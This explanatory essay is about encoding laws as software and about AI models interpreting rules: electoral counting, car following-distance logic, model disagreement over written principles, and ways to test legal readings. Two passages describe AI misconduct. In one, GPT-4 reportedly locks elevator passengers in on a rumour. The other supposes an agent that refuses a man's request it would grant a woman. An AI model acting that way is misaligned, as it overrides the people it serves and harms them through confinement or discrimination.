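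Coppola ran three possible readings of this step on the votes from the 2022 election. The reading that officials use gives the same result whatever the order of the constituencies, unless there are ties. The most direct reading, which handles one constituency after another, gave 560 different outcomes in 1,000 random orders. In 29% of those orders, it left one or two seats that no rule in the text could assign. In the order of the official worksheets, four of the deputies it elected differed from those elected under the officials' reading, and the third reading left two seats empty.

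These differences probably don't come from mistakes in the code. Under the official reading, Coppola's program matched the real result for 389 of the 391 seats it covered, and a parliamentary committee was already investigating the other two. Italy's officials had therefore filled the gap sensibly long before anyone measured it, but a programmer with only the statute could easily have chosen another reading.

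### Keeping a safe distance

Engineers who want to prove that a self-driving car obeys traffic law often write the rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "within three seconds" to ordinary logic. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows down or stops. A first version in temporal logic might be:

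always (if a car is directly ahead, the gap to it is at least D).

The coder now has to choose D. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed v, and the driver behind takes t seconds to react. The front car slows down at a rate a, and the car behind slows down at a rate b, which is no greater than a. The second car needs vt + v²/2b metres to stop, while the first needs only v²/2a, so the smallest safe gap is

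D = vt + v²/2b − v²/2a.

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), this gives very different distances depending on the assumptions.

| Reaction time | Front car | Car behind | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Brakes at 8 m/s² | Brakes at 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 1 second | Brakes at 8 m/s² | Brakes at 6 m/s² | 49 m |
| 2 seconds | Brakes at 8 m/s² | Brakes at 8 m/s² | 60 m |
| 1 second | Hits an obstacle and stops dead | Brakes at 8 m/s² | 86 m |

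The treaty's wording is consistent with every row. "Suddenly stops" could easily include hitting an obstacle, but a car that stayed 86 metres behind the one in front would be hard to use on a busy motorway, because other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

When another driver does that, the car behind breaks the formula without having done anything wrong. The coder could allow it time to recover:

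always (if the gap is less than D, then within three seconds it is at least D).

This version creates a new loophole, because a car could follow much too closely for 2.9 seconds, drop back for an instant and close up again, repeating this for the whole journey. Allowing the three seconds only after another car has changed lanes would fix that, but the coder then has to define when a lane change begins and ends. A car that brakes hard to meet the three-second limit may also endanger the car behind it. The coder must also decide whether the rule applies in a slow queue and how much error to allow in the measured distance.

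Writing rules as code doesn't always expose their faults. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) examines European traffic regulations whose numerical rules have unintended mathematical consequences. It concludes that some of these consequences could have gone unnoticed even if legislators had written the rules in pseudocode, an informal notation between prose and a program.

### Models as interpreters

People who want AI systems to interpret laws propose having a language model read the treaty and judge each situation, which it can do without a preset value for D. This removes the coder's choices, but the model still has to fill the same gaps and may fill them differently each time.

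*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm, and it takes priority over obeying orders. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator and had heard from a passenger that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. In this scenario, a couple who seemed unaware of this got in and insisted on going to the lobby.

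GPT-4 shut the doors and locked them in. The researchers later told it that time had passed, and it let the people out because keeping them there might do more harm than good. The first law can support either decision, since it covers harm from acting and from not acting. It doesn't specify how far to trust a rumour or how to weigh a risk of infection against imprisonment. This was a single conversation with an old model, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how models generally behave.

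Their main experiment used 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for Claude. Five open-weight models judged whether chatbots' replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85% for two rules, including one that requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

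Some of this disagreement probably arises because the rules have little to do with the conversations. For example, it is hard to judge whether a soup recipe shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit. A court would normally ask first whether the rule applied at all, but He and colleagues point out that the usual methods of training models on written principles don't explicitly include this step.

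They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges think a reply complies, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 0 when all five judges agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

He and colleagues then tried to reduce disagreement in two ways, testing each on 5,000 conversations. In one, they told all five models how to interpret the rule, using one of 12 strategies based on legal methods, such as reading it narrowly or broadly. They tested this on five of the most disputed rules. Disagreement was highest, or close to highest, when the models received no strategy. But how much the strategies helped depended on the rule, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

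Allowing fewer strategies can increase disagreement, although they argue that it can't. Suppose 11 of the 12 strategies lead to "complies" and one doesn't, which gives an entropy of about 0.41. If a developer allows only two strategies, including the exception, the entropy rises to 1. Requiring a single strategy should work better if it is precise enough to give one answer and the models follow it.

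### Agreement from asking for less

The other way was to rewrite the rules. He and colleagues did this for five rules, which the table shows in shortened form. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger model judged replies under those wordings 12 times, using a different strategy each time.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
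| Respect privacy, family and property | Don't infringe these rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Small edits reduced average entropy by 87%, from 0.335 to 0.045, which is a large improvement. The researchers chose revisions that most of their seven human reviewers didn't consider a substantial change in meaning.

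The first revision seems to change what the system has to do, though. The original rule was a duty to oppose torture, and the revised rule is only a prohibition. A soup recipe satisfies the prohibition, so the interpreters no longer have anything to disagree about. But a chatbot that politely changed the subject when a user defended slavery would probably break the original rule and satisfy the revised one. The second and third revisions also replace a duty to respect something with a prohibition on violating it. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from requiring less of the system.

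One model, playing 12 interpreters, made every judgement in this part of the study. Separate models might still disagree about the revised rules, and He and colleagues leave tests with several judges for later work. They acknowledge that more consistent judgements may not match what the rule's author intended.

Every competent model would agree on how to apply a useless rule, such as one requiring a reply to contain at least one letter. Models can also agree on a bad reading of a good rule. If five models read Fuller's railway-station law literally, they would all fine the passenger who dozed off while waiting for his train. A shared misreading is quite possible, since models often failed on the same tasks when they wrote formal specifications.

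### Obeying every law every time

Even a model that reads a law correctly may apply it in a way that nobody wanted. More than forty scholars discussed this at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions but does not present them as a consensus.

One worry was that an agent that always complies resembles a police force that catches every offence. People often resent complete enforcement, even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. The proceedings also mention European data-protection law, parts of which regulators rarely enforce. If software monitored compliance everywhere, those parts could have serious effects that legislators never intended. The 498 speeding tickets are a small example, since a literal reading of the law could justify each one.

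*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that many laws depend on officials being lenient and having limited time. It recommends that a government that automates one stage of enforcement, such as detecting offences, deliberately keep human judgement or delay in another. This would have prevented most of the 498 tickets, because no officer has time to approve one every eight seconds.

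The same idea is harder to apply to an agent that obeys the law before anyone enforces it. The proceedings suggest that agents probably shouldn't comply perfectly with many laws, but then somebody has to decide how much they may deviate. If a developer lets its delivery vans exceed the speed limit by five miles per hour, it takes over a decision that used to belong to police officers and makes it for every van at once.

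Refusing to break one law can break another. Suppose an agent learns from crime statistics that men are more often violent, so it refuses a man's request that it would grant a woman. It may be trying to prevent a crime, but the refusal could be illegal discrimination. Checking the agent's reading of the criminal law wouldn't reveal this problem.

### How to test a reading

Models already do well in law exams. According to the proceedings, GPT-3.5 got no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 got several A+ grades in 2025. These grades are good evidence of legal knowledge, but an exam measures agreement with an examiner, usually on questions written to have a gradable answer.

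The proceedings give several reasons to be careful with such tests. The questions may not resemble real cases, the law may have changed since someone wrote them, and the answers may have leaked into a model's training data. Law also differs between countries. Court judgments are an imperfect source of correct answers because judges often deliberately leave out part of the reasoning that led to their decision.

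Bae checks a reading of the law in a better way, by comparing it with records that the reader didn't write. The question is whether a Korean company legally counted as a small or medium enterprise on a given date. Publicly listed companies state this in their annual reports, which gave Bae 10,901 answers, one for each company and year.

In 2015, Korea replaced its tests of staff and capital with tests of revenue. Companies that qualified under the old tests could keep their status until 31 March 2018, but this provision is at the end of the amending decree, where a coder who read only the main text of the law would miss it. Bae first coded the law without the provision, and the results agreed with 83–86% of the companies' statements. Adding it raised agreement to 89–90%.

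The records also helped with a dispute about what the law means. Companies that outgrow the limits normally keep small-company status for three more years, but it was unclear whether companies protected until March 2018 could have those three years as well. Bae had read the provision as excluding these companies, and the records supported this in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings gave different answers. This evidence is moderate because companies can also misunderstand the law, and the same company can appear in several years.

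Bae also had four language models write rules for the same decision. Giving them the right provisions seemed to help more when the rules were graded against Bae's own reading of the law than against the companies' statements. Part of this difference comes from how Bae set up the comparison, but it illustrates the danger of letting one person interpret the law, write the reference answer and grade the models.

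Companies' statements are evidence of what people do, while courts have the authority to settle what a law means. A stronger test would therefore use court decisions that the models couldn't have seen:

1. Researchers would collect disputes that courts decided after the models' training had ended.
2. They would give several models the law and the documents that both sides filed. They would leave out the judge's summary of the facts, because a judge writes it knowing the outcome.
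3. Each model would record its reading and its decision.
4. Lawyers who didn't know the outcome would do the same.
5. The researchers would compare all the answers with the courts' decisions, and report the cases where the models were unanimous separately.

Suppose five models agreed in 800 cases out of 1,000, and the courts rejected their shared answer in 120 of those. The models would then be wrong in 15% of the cases where they agreed. If the lawyers also got most of those 120 cases wrong, the law was probably hard to predict. If the lawyers got most of them right, the models would share a misreading that comparing their answers could not reveal. The researchers should also include ordinary cases that never reached a court, since people mostly litigate the doubtful ones.

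No court decides what an AI company's own principles mean, so the people who wrote them would have to. Several of them could judge the same conversations separately, before seeing any model's answers. If they agreed and every model's answer differed from theirs, the models would be wrong and the company could correct them. But if the writers disagreed, the rule wouldn't yet have a settled meaning, and rewriting it until the models all gave the same answer would give it a meaning the writers hadn't agreed on.
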